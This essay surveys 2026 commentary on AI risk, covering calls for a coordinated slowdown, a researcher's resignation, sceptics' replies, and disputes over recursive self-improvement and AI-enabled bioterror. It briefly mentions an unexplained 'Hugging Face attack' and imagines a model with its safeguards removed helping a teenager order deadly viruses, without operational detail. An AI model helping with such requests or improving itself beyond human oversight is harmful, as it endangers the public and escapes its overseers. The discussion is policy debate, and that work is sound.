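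Within days Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies slow down together, with checks that each kept to the agreement, so that safety work could catch up. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the prospect that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed. Barack Obama urged Democrats to concentrate on the danger. Bernie Sanders was drafting his ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who worked on it. President Trump resisted calls for a slowdown.

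Smith couldn't say why Coxon had attracted so much more attention than earlier researchers who quit with similar warnings, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. The fear was already public. In a large survey published in 2024, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction or something comparable at 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Smith suggested that people may have been readier to listen because of the Hugging Face attack, or because AI had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

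Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.*, better explains why Coxon's resignation mattered. He didn't think it important at first, because he already knew that many AI company employees believed their work might kill everybody. Most people, he writes, didn't know or believe that. Altman, Amodei and Musk had all said that AI was very dangerous but kept building it, so the public took their warnings for advertising or an attempt to get rules written in their favour. But Coxon resigned, as an ordinary person would expect of somebody with those beliefs.

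Yglesias wanted to help readers understand the employees who stayed, and to advise those employees. He also proposed a sequence of steps to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors. He explained that fear of AI had helped create the industry. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 because they didn't want Google alone to control a dangerous technology. They also planned to share their work openly, which most people in AI safety have since decided was a mistake.

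He asked sceptics to argue about the danger itself and stop calling the people who worry about it strange. Anyone who devoted a career to superintelligence ten years ago was bound to be eccentric, he wrote, as founders of unlikely companies often are, and many of these people had foreseen the industry's growth well enough to get rich. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats fear of AI as a cult, though foreseeing the industry's growth doesn't prove them right that AI will kill people.

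### The reply from Pethokoukis

James Pethokoukis disagreed with all of this in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (21 September 2026). He thought calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence had been inevitable, and blamed them on people across the political spectrum who dislike the risk and disruption that come with technology and markets.

The best-known proposals for a ban came from Sanders and from Yudkowsky and Soares, none of whom is an abundance writer. Piper, who is closer to the movement, had asked only for regulation in her article published the day before Coxon's announcement. Aversion to disruption doesn't explain her position well, since she strongly favors building. It doesn't explain Yglesias's position either, since he has campaigned for more housing for years.

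Pethokoukis did not soften his position. In October, he wrote in *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026) that people who expect doom had taken their script from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which humanity has banned thinking machines. He preferred Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, in which a society gets through one crisis after another by being patient. The Hugging Face breach doesn't refute his view from May that Mythos hadn't changed the right policy, because he doubts that regulators would handle the danger well.

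Steven Pinker, the psychologist who made a long case for human progress in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), also kept his position. When Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about AI, Pinker declined but sent written arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander, who had described Pinker's public writing on the subject as dishonourable, replied with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander 2026).

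### Evidence, public mood or company leaders

The September alarm probably did not convert these writers, because they had reached their positions earlier. Yglesias had worried about AI since 2021 and Klein since at least 2023. Smith changed his mind in early 2026, and Thompson concluded in May that AI was abnormal. Piper's September article followed years of similar warnings. Politicians had been moving the other way. Before the September alarm, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024, and that the opportunity from AI was driving many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. Smith became more afraid during a period when a writer who only followed the public mood would have become calmer.

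The September alarm gave them a larger audience. Yglesias, who had avoided writing too much about AI, now thought a general political columnist could write something useful about it. Smith wrote that sceptics, and China, needed to become "properly scared". The public reaction only partly fits Smith's theory about warnings. He had said people would need to see a small version of the danger, and they had just seen one in the Hugging Face attack. But they then responded to a warning about superintelligence, the subject he had told Shapira would never move Washington, and senators drafted bills about it.

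Company leaders probably had less influence than company employees. Altman, Amodei and Musk had warned for years without persuading Smith, and their joint call for a slowdown came after most of these writers had taken their positions. But the writers depend on the companies for much of what they know. Klein's first column drew on years of conversations with people who build AI, and Thompson's September essay on interviews with them, some off the record. Piper relied on the companies' plans for automating research.

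In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who calls himself a moderate, writes that he thinks the competitive culture of the San Francisco companies amplifies any worry about AI. He recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. In his view, the step from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to human extinction "feels very religious". His account could explain why employees' estimates are so high, which is a reason to read them carefully. It can't explain away the attack, which happened regardless of how employees feel and which OpenAI had good reason to play down.

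Evidence about AI self-improvement is harder to judge from outside. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith 2026) sets out the dispute as it stood on 20 November. In September the writer Ramez Naam had argued on Smith's blog that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that each further gain would need much more computing power and money, and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. By November the claim about speed looked weak. The testing group METR, using Anthropic's private data, guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of a recent acceleration there. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that progress had sped up, though each improvement cost more than the one before, which makes a runaway explosion less likely. Smith thought that deciding how much of METR's report to believe took a lot of guesswork, because nobody outside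 can check the data.

By then Smith had grown "increasingly skeptical" that people should be arguing about self-improvement and slowdowns at all. His main fear had not changed since early in the year. In August, in *Here's how we're all going to die*, Smith (2026) had imagined an angry 16-year-old in 2029 who uses a Chinese model with its safeguards removed to order deadly viruses. The model isn't the most advanced of its day, and it does exactly what the boy asks.

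Smith's story leads to different policies from Yudkowsky's. A slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI would do little about an older model that anybody can download, and making models more obedient would not help either. Smith's fear better supports checking what laboratories make and for whom, as DNA-order screening already tries to do. On 4 December, introducing a conversation about possible defences, Smith and Naam (2026), in *AI biosecurity*, called engineered disease the most pressing issue facing humanity. Naam took part although he doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, so people can agree about viruses without agreeing about superintelligence.
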